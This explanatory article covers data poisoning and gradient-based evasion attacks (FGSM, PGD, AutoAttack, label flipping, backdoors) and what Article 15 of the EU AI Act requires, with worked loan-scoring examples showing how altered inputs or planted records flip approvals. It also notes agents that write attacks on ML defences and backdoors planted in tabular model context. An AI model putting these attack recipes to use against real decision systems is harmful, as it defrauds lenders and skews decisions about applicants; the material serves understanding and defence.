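# Data poisoning and gradient-based attacks on high-risk AI systems, and what Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

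## How a high-risk AI system depends on its data

A machine-learning system learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A lender that wants software to judge loan applications can supply records of past loans and their outcomes, and a training program uses them to work out how income, debts and other facts relate to repayment. The resulting system then scores each new application. Its scores depend on both the training data and the input data, which in this case is the information in the application. Anyone who can alter either can change what the system does without touching its code.

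The study of such manipulation is called adversarial machine learning. Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data to change how the trained model behaves. Evasion leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that the model makes a mistake about it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Many evasion attacks are gradient-based, meaning they use the mathematics of training to find a damaging change. The best-known gradient-based method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be resilient to poisoning and evasion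 attacks.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

An AI system can be high-risk because of product safety rules or because of its use, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page has the legal text of both routes. The product route covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications, remote biometric identification and evaluating people's creditworthiness. A system on that list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Loan scoring cannot qualify, because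 processing personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation is profiling.

Lawmakers have since narrowed the product route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) excluded AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For machinery, the main technical requirements now move into the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from EUROGIP, a French body on occupational risks. None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

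### From loan records to a lending decision

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, built a loan-scoring system using steps typical of the industry. They started with 396,030 loans made through Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. The data had 28 fields, including the loan amount, the interest rate, the borrower's annual income and the ratio of debts to income. In general, applicants state some of this information, credit bureaus supply some, and lenders set the interest rate themselves. Someone could plant or change a record at any of these sources. The raw data also contained values that can hardly be right, such as a debt-to-income ratio of 9,999 when the average was about 17, so a planted record would be among other errors.

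Each record then needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give. For loans, the label is either "fully paid" or "charged off", meaning the lender has written the debt off as a loss. In other fields, people assign labels by hand, as when radiologists mark scans. An attacker who can write to the loan database could switch a label from "charged off" to "fully paid" and leave the rest of the record unchanged. The loans had terms of 36 or 60 months, so a record may sit in storage for years before anyone trains a model on it.

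Niewzwaag and colleagues then prepared the data by dropping fields that had too many gaps or added little, turning categories into numbers, removing implausible values and rescaling every continuous field to run from 0 to 1. About 9.5% of the records lacked the number of mortgage accounts, and the researchers filled those gaps with averages for borrowers with a similar total number of credit accounts. A planted record can affect the values filled into genuine records, because its own value enters the average. An attacker can also target the cleaning script and the software libraries it uses.

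Developers then split the prepared data into sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use a validation set to choose between settings, such as how long to train, and a test set, which the model has not seen, to make the final estimate of accuracy. Niewzwaag and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Tampering with the test set falsifies the accuracy estimate without changing the model. If the data are poisoned before the split, the poison ends up in both the training and test sets, and a model that has learned the false pattern will score well on test records that contain it.

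The lender may start with a model that somebody else has already trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the lender's own records. Those records also count as training data. If someone tampered with the pre-trained model, checking the lender's records will not reveal it. The AI Act calls this tampering model poisoning. Machine-learning papers use the same term for malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train one model jointly by sending updates to a central server.

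In deployment, an application goes through the same preparation, the model returns a probability of repayment, and the system compares that probability with a threshold to decide whether to offer or refuse the loan. An applicant can misstate an answer, and an intruder can change the data in transit or replace the stored model. Niewzwaag and colleagues judged that an applicant could plausibly manipulate six fields: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on credit cards and other revolving credit, the share of that credit in use, the purpose of the loan, and the postcode. They did not include the interest rate, which had the strongest correlation with the outcome.

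The lender may also train the next version of the system on loans that the current version granted, once their outcomes are known, so a false application today can become false training data later.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The simplest model that Niewzwaag and colleagues tested, logistic regression, has one weight w for each input x, plus a constant b. It separated good loans from bad about as well as the neural network and the transformer that they also tried. Its formula is

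p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)))

where p is the estimated probability of repayment. A positive weight means that a higher value of that input raises the score. The neural network has far more parameters: 45,000 weights just to connect its three hidden layers of 150 units.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Write y = 1 for a repaid loan and y = 0 for a default. The usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome, binary cross-entropy, is

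L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is close to zero when the model gives the actual outcome a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Defaults were much rarer than repayments in the Lending Club data, so Niewzwaag and colleagues gave errors on defaults more weight.

The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when some number changes slightly. For a weight in logistic regression it is

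∂L/∂wᵢ = (p − y) xᵢ

Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Niewzwaag and colleagues made up to 20 passes through the data, taking 32 records at a time.

The gradient of the loss can also be computed with respect to the applicant's data, with the weights held fixed. It is then (p − y) wᵢ, with the weight wᵢ replacing the input xᵢ in the gradient used for training. An attacker who changes the data in the direction that raises the loss makes the model more wrong about that applicant.

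Suppose a model has two inputs, income and the share of available credit in use, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Income has a weight of 2, credit use has a weight of −3, and the constant is 1.4. An applicant who will default has an income of 0.3 and credit use of 0.8. The model's predicted probability of repayment is 0.40, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 refuses the loan. The gradient of the loss is 0.80 with respect to income and −1.20 with respect to credit use, so the loss rises if the applicant states a higher income and lower credit use. Shifting each input by 0.1 in those directions raises the probability to 0.52, and the lender approves the loan.

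The same arithmetic shows how poisoning works. If this applicant's record is in the training data with its true label, default, then p − y is 0.40 and training correctly lowers both weights. If an attacker changes the label to repaid, p − y becomes −0.60, so training raises both weights and later applicants get higher scores than they should. Large networks have no formula this short, but standard training software uses the same procedure to compute gradients on weights and on inputs.

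### Integrity and the threat model

Security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the model without authority, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A lender loses confidentiality if borrowers' records leak, integrity if someone switches a repayment label, and availability if the application site goes down. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a training course on AI and data protection, gives the example of a hospital where patients may undergo inadequate procedures if someone tampers with the data behind treatment decisions.

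Integrity tools such as checksums and access controls can confirm that a file has not changed since it was stored or sent, but not that an applicant's stated income was true or that a training record was accurate when it was stored. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system misperform and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Data can also go wrong by accident. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a new X-ray machine whose images look different from those a model was trained on. They interpret the Act as dealing with such accidents under robustness and with deliberate attacks under cybersecurity.

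A threat model states what a defender assumes about the attacker. In general security work, it covers the points open to attack, the likely attackers, and the likelihood and impact of each threat. Machine-learning research usually defines it more narrowly, by the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

An attacker who poisons data may want to cause one wrong decision, such as a loan for an applicant who will default, or to damage the model more generally. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning that ruins a model for all its users as an availability attack.

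Attacks range from white-box, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, to black-box, in which the attacker sees only its outputs or less. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. An attack that computes a gradient from the model's own weights is white-box. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and justify the strong assumptions of white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

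An attacker's access is separate from what the attacker knows. It may include the training records, their labels, the model, the source code or the inputs of a deployed system, or it may be limited to sending queries and reading the answers.

The budget limits the size of the attacker's change. For evasion, the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to an input under some stated measure. Niewzwaag and colleagues applied ε = 0.1 to each field separately, so no field could move by more than a tenth of its scaled range. The equivalent change in dollars depends on how the data was cleaned. Raw incomes ran from 0 to about $8.7 million, and a tenth of that range, about $870,000, would be an implausible misstatement on a loan form. Removing the extreme values narrows the range, so the same ε allows a smaller change. For poisoning, the budget is usually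 the number or share of training records that the attacker controls.

A claim that a system withstands attack applies only to the threat model used to test it. A scoring system that withstands applicants who inflate their income may fail at once against an employee with write access to the loan database.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning happens before or during training. False records change the model's parameters, and the change lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data. One successful attack can therefore affect every later decision, or every decision about a chosen kind of applicant. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input while the system is in use. This leaves the parameters and other applicants' scores unchanged, so the attacker has to alter an input for each decision they want to influence.

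Poisoning is harder to recover from than evasion, which leaves the lender with a bad loan but the same model as before. Correcting one loan does not repair a poisoned model, so the lender has to find the false records among hundreds of thousands and train again. But poisoning is in some ways harder to carry out, because the attacker usually has to act without knowing what the rest of the data will look like, how the lender will clean it or when training will take place. Someone attempting evasion can often submit an input, see the answer and try again.

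A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker typically poisons the training data first and puts the trigger into an input later. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack that requires control of both. Tabular foundation models can take labelled examples as context at the moment of use, without retraining for the new task. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a backdoor planted through that context, which an inspection of the original training data would not have found.

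Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an optimisation method that can be used for both evasion and poisoning. It takes a small step along the gradient, moves the result back inside a permitted set, and repeats. Researchers mostly use it for evasion, where it changes the model's input by no more than a limit, ε. They sometimes use it to craft poisons by adjusting training records to increase the harm to a model that learns from them.

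## Projected gradient descent and other attacks on input data

An attacker who alters an input cannot touch the model's parameters θ and can only choose δ, the change to the input x. If y is the correct answer, the most damaging choice solves this problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here, S is the set of changes the budget permits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated many earlier attacks as different ways of solving this maximization problem. The loss is a proxy for the attacker's real aim, a wrong decision. In a yes-or-no model with a threshold of 0.5, the decision becomes wrong when the loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

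A norm, which measures the size of δ, usually defines the budget. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one field. With an L-infinity budget of ε, every field can change by up to ε at the same time, so the permitted inputs fill a box around the original. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L2 budget, the permitted inputs fill a ball around the original, and a large change to one field leaves less room to change the others. Some attacks use the L0 norm, which counts the changed fields regardless of how much each one changes. Niewzwaag and colleagues set an L-infinity budget for loan applications.

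### The fast gradient sign method

For a small change, the loss rises by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to input i. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker can maximise each term separately, by moving that input the full distance ε in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ. This gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the list of all the gᵢ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient computation.

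Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why changes too small to notice can have large effects. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attack that changes each input by ε shifts the score by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the shift is 0.015 for three inputs but about 15 for the 3,072 values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. They tested a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. A neural network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

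FGSM is now the weakest attack in common use. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on attack strength, so a model that fails against it has no useful robustness.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD replaces the single large step with several small ones and computes a new gradient each time. With an L-infinity budget, the update is

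xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity box, any field that has moved further than ε from its original value goes back to exactly ε. For the L2 ball, the whole change shrinks in proportion until its length is ε. The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

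Suppose a loan model scores applicants by z = 2a − 3b + c, where a, b and c are fields scaled from 0 to 1, and approves a loan when z is above 0. An applicant with the values (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) scores −0.1, and the lender correctly refuses the loan. The gradient of the loss is the predicted probability of repayment times the weights (2, −3, 1), so its signs are plus, minus, plus. PGD starts from the applicant's true values, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and proceeds as follows.

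| Step | Before projection | After projection | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | −0.10 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.36, 0.14) | (0.54, 0.36, 0.14) | 0.14 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.32, 0.18) | (0.58, 0.32, 0.18) | 0.38 |
| 3 | (0.62, 0.28, 0.22) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.50 |

The first step is already enough for approval, but PGD keeps raising the loss. The third step overshoots the budget in all three fields, and the projection brings the point back to a corner of the box. The lender approves with a score of 0.5. After projection, a fourth step would end at the same corner.

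FGSM with a step of 0.1 reaches that corner at once. The gradient of a linear model has the same signs everywhere, so recomputing it doesn't improve the attack, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that their method finds the true worst case for logistic regression. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an L2 variant, which steps along the gradient divided by its L2 norm. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the best change here is about (0.053, −0.080, 0.027), and the score reaches only 0.27. The corner is outside that budget because its straight-line distance from the original is 0.17. An ε of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the norm.

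Deep networks often consist of many linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at its edge. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM versions lay in different pieces, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. A full-size step therefore follows a gradient that becomes inaccurate partway. This is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, though FGSM, the attack they derived from it, works.

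PGD usually starts from a random point inside the permitted set, because the gradient at the original input may be zero or may lead to a poor local maximum, where the loss is higher than at neighbouring points but lower than elsewhere. The attacker can restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss. In the loan example, every start leads to the same corner within five steps, because no field has to change by more than 0.2. In a deep network, different starts lead to different end points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found many separate maxima, with loss values so similar that further restarts gained little.

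These attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer t in advance and changes the input x in steps that lower L(θ, x, t), the loss measured as if t were correct. The two kinds of attack are the same for a yes-or-no loan decision, which has only one wrong answer, but they differ for a scanner that chooses between several diagnoses.

### Keeping the altered input realistic

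Basic PGD can produce a loan application that could not exist. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists four kinds of rule that tabular data must obey. Some fields cannot be changed by the attacker, some have upper and lower bounds, some accept only whole numbers or listed categories, and some are linked to other fields, as a debt-to-income ratio is to the income on the same form.

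An attack's success can depend on which fields the attacker can change. In the loan example, suppose the lender takes b from a credit bureau, so the applicant cannot change it. The applicant can still raise a to 0.6 and c to 0.2, which gives a score of 0.2 and an approval. If the applicant controls only c, the score reaches exactly 0 and the lender refuses the loan.

A single step of the attack can be too small to change a field that takes only whole numbers. If a field counts up to ten credit accounts, ε = 0.1 permits a change of one account, but a step of 0.04 is only 0.4 of an account. Rounding after every step would return the field to its starting value each time, so the attack has to round later.

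For linked fields, Simonetto and colleagues subtract from the loss a penalty that grows the further the input is from satisfying the rules. After each step, they recalculate any field that a formula fixes from the others. An earlier version of PGD with penalties had barely worked. On a credit-scoring dataset, it left one network's accuracy at 68.3%, while the new version, which also adapts its step size, cut it to 0.2%. On network-traffic data with 360 linear rules, however, the new version did not reduce the accuracy of any of the five networks. The researchers then combined it with a search that breeds and selects candidate inputs without using gradients. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies both attacks to tabular foundation models.

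### Attacks without access to gradients

An attacker who cannot see the model's parameters can train a substitute on similar data or download a public model for the same task, run PGD on it, and submit the resulting input to the real system. This transfer attack works because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, but it is usually weaker than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. One of their image models scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD on its own gradients, and 64.2% when the altered images came from a separately trained copy.

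A query attack uses the real system's answers. If the lender in the worked example reveals the score, the applicant can submit a = 0.51 instead of 0.50, see the score rise from −0.10 to −0.08, and infer that the slope for a is 2. Two more queries give the slopes for b and c. An image has thousands of values, so practical methods try to use fewer queries. One of them, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help.

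When a system reveals only its decision, an attacker can test points along different directions from the original input to find the direction in which the decision flips after the shortest distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses a substitute model's gradients to guide this search.

### Physical patches and text

An attacker who cannot edit a digital image may be able to put something in front of the camera. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that can change the scene by any amount, but only within a small area. The attacker designs it by following the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels over many images, varying the patch's position, angle and lighting so that one print works in many scenes. A universal perturbation also causes a model to make errors on many different images, but it is a faint change that normally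 covers the whole picture.

Physical conditions weaken these attacks. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers tested 31 million patterns against surveillance AI. The results were promising, but there was a significant gap between simulation and real use. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) discusses a printed hat patch that interferes with face recognition. The patch was much less effective on models other than the one its designers had used, and a guard who noticed it might look more closely at the wearer.

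Text has no equivalent of a step of 0.04, because there are no intermediate values between one word and another. Attackers can use the gradient to estimate which substitutions would change the loss most, try some of them on the model, keep the best and repeat. The budget usually limits how many words or characters they can change, and the text should still mean the same thing to a human reader. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few changed characters or extra spaces once fooled sentiment classifiers, but that recent language models resist such simple changes.

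### From PGD to AutoAttack

Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to attack networks and to train them, by including altered images in the training data. They then tested the trained networks against increasingly strong attacks. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, one network was 95.6% accurate against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered photographs to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The researchers conjectured that a network that resisted PGD would resist any attack that relied only on gradients.

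PGD became the standard test, and many researchers published defences that seemed to pass it. Some of these defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one major conference and circumvented seven.

This failure can also happen by accident. If a logistic regression's output p is so close to y that the computer rounds it to exactly y, the gradient (p − y)wᵢ is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in models that read marks on ballots. On two neural networks, all 500 filled-in marks tested gave a zero gradient at the first step. A tester who counted only successful attacks would have concluded that these models were robust.

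Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. They also designed a loss based on the ratio between gaps in the model's raw scores. This ratio stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant, which can make a model more confident without changing its decisions.

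AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the new loss, FAB (which looks for the smallest change that causes an error), and Square Attack. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set of attacks cut it to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model's robust accuracy fell from the reported 64.25% to zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, higher than that of many later models. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the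 strongest possible attack.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely heavily on these methods. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses AutoAttack to measure robustness and takes its comparisons from RobustBench, a public benchmark. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a defence with white-box attacks published between 2014 and 2020, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses AutoAttack to look for misleading gradients. The gradients are probably unreliable if Square Attack, which has no access to them, does more damage than attacks that do, or if adding PGD steps reduces the damage.

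Newer attacks are stronger in some settings. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on nine image networks. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best known result across all sizes of change to the input. APGD was among the four best, with σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. Some of the attacks compared maximise errors within a fixed limit on the size of the change, as PGD does, while others look for the smallest change that causes an error.

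The choice of software library mattered as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A provider that tested with the weaker version would overestimate its model's robustness.

Other researchers have used attacks that need no projection. A Frank-Wolfe attack moves part of the way towards a point on the edge of the permitted set, so it never leaves the set. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) found that the basic version reduced accuracy more than PGD on all three model types and both datasets tested.

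AI agents can now do part of an attacker's work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the papers and code for published defences and asked them to write programs that break those defences. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the defences in real research code. Later that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that a group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of versions simplified for teaching. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised new gradient-based attacks on text models and that these attacks outperformed existing methods.

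### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many security practitioners doubt that criminals attack AI systems this way. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

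Their explanation is that attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third used only their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning with other methods at each layer, and an attacker has to get past every layer.

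Raff and colleagues go further and rate white-box evasion as impractical for the average company, since an intruder with that much access usually has easier options. For example, someone who can alter a medical scan undetected could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. They consider black-box and gray-box evasion realistic, but cite an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Similar limits apply to software that detects intruders in computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see such a model's gradients nor query it, and that the links between its input fields rule out many changes to the input.

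Nasr and colleagues give the best reply, while accepting that documented gradient attacks on production systems are very rare. They studied Magika, a neural network that identifies file types and helps Gmail send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so anyone could compute its gradients. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, so the file could go to the wrong scanner. With Gmail's permission, the researchers got malware samples past the entire detection process, and found this easier than disguising the malware by the usual methods. Google has since deployed a defended version of the model.

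The Gmail attack shows that attackers can get white-box access without a break-in, although it was a researchers' demonstration and not evidence that criminals use gradients. A provider gives attackers the same opportunity if it publishes its model or ships it inside a product that customers can take apart. Raff and colleagues count shipping a model in such a product among the few situations where a company needs a robust model. A lender that keeps its model private and limits queries has more reason to worry about applicants who lie about their income than about gradient attacks.

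The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because an application altered with PGD looks like any other, and if the borrower defaults, the lender sees an ordinary bad loan. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers avoid gradients. Their economic argument depends on the cost of expertise, and AI agents that can write attacks are likely to reduce that cost.

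## Poisoned training data that weakens or steers a model

An attacker who poisons training data does not need to alter the input that the model later gets wrong. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, which rules out evasion, but it can send its own emails to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data.

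### Aims of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in how many cases they are meant to affect. An availability attack, or indiscriminate poisoning, lowers accuracy for everyone. A targeted attack changes the outcome for one chosen case, such as a single loan application, without affecting other decisions. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed the intermediate aim of raising the error rate for one group of cases. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) calls this the more realistic objective and notes that some groups are more vulnerable than others.

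Jagielski and colleagues measure an attack by its target damage, which is the rise in the error rate among the cases the attacker wants to harm, and its collateral damage, which is the rise among all other cases. Low collateral damage helps hide the attack. If the targeted group makes up 1% of the test set and its error rate rises by 50 percentage points while other error rates stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

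### Label flipping

The simplest poisoning attack changes only the labels of some training records. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes random label flips from flips that the attacker selects for their effect. Random flips require no knowledge of the model, only a way to change labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists some realistic ones, including tampered annotation software, an employee of a data provider, and control of some crowd workers.

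Randomly changing training labels does modest damage. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three kinds of model on 8,000 images of handwritten digits after giving some of the images a random wrong label. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.1% on clean data to 87.7% with 5% of labels wrong, and to 83.0% with 20% wrong. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point even at 20%. On pictures of clothing, a linear support vector machine lost the most accuracy, up to 6.6 points. One likely reason the losses are small is that random errors push a model in many directions and partly cancel out.

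False labels do more harm when they are concentrated on one group. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on census records, using a small neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They defined groups by education, race and gender, kept those with 10 to 100 records, and added one falsely labelled record for each genuine member of a group. The error rate rose by 46.7 percentage points in the worst-hit group and by an average of 14.8 points across the ten worst-hit groups. Results for single groups this small are noisy. When the researchers added twice as many false records, the largest rise was only 25 points.

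The same researchers also attacked a model trained on 25,000 small photographs. With 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the data, they produced an error rate of 74% in one group of similar pictures. They assumed the attacker could not see the training data or the model's parameters but had other data from the same source.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* applies label flipping to the rows that a tabular foundation model receives as context. It relabels some malicious rows as benign and measures how far accuracy on ordinary inputs falls.

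### Moving a loan threshold

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1 and sets its approval threshold midway between the mean score of past borrowers who repaid and the mean score of those who defaulted. It has records of 100 repaid loans with a mean score of 0.7 and 100 defaults with a mean score of 0.3. The threshold is 0.50, so the lender refuses an applicant who scores 0.48.

An attacker now adds ten false records with a score of 0.0 and the label "repaid":

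mean of "repaid" records = (100 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.0) / 110 = 0.636

threshold = (0.636 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.468

The lender now approves the applicant, who scores 0.48. The 10 false records make up 4.8% of the 210 records in the data, and seven would have been enough. As a side effect, the lender also approves everyone else who scores between 0.468 and 0.50.

Flipping existing labels works less well here. If the attacker relabels ten defaults with a score of 0.3 as repaid, the threshold falls only to 0.482, and the lender still refuses the applicant. The false records at 0.0 have more influence because they lie far from the genuine ones, though that distance also makes them easier to spot.

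### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

In the loan example, the attacker can work out the best poison by hand. If all ten false records have the score v, the threshold is 0.468 + 0.045v, so the attacker should make v as low as possible. For most models there is no such formula. Write D for the clean training data, P for the poisoned records and θ for the model's parameters. The attacker's problem is then

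minimise A(θ*(P)) over all permitted P, where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ P)

L is the ordinary training loss, which the developer minimises, and A is a loss that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, A is the loss on the chosen case, measured as if the wrong answer were correct. In an availability attack, A is the negative of the ordinary loss on clean test data. The problem is called bilevel because it contains one minimisation inside another. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats it as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker, as leader, moves first and the developer, as follower, responds.

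Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train a model to learn what any given poison does. Improving the poison with gradients is harder still, because the attacker must know how the trained parameters respond to a small change in one record. For a neural network, this means differentiating through every step of training. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, differentiated through only a few steps at a time. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculate that it still needed as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. They estimate that using it to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that need less computation.

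### Gradient ascent on a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary depends only on the records at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. As long as the same records stay in each of these groups, the boundary changes smoothly as one record moves, so an attacker can compute the effect of a small move without differentiating through training.

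*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack that adds a mislabelled image to an SVM's training set. The attacker copies an image from one class and gives it the label of the other. They then compute how changing each pixel would affect the trained SVM's loss on a separate validation set, move the image a small step in the direction that raises this loss, and update the SVM. They repeat these steps until the loss stops rising. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also changes an image in small steps to raise a loss, but it uses the loss on the altered image itself and leaves the model fixed.

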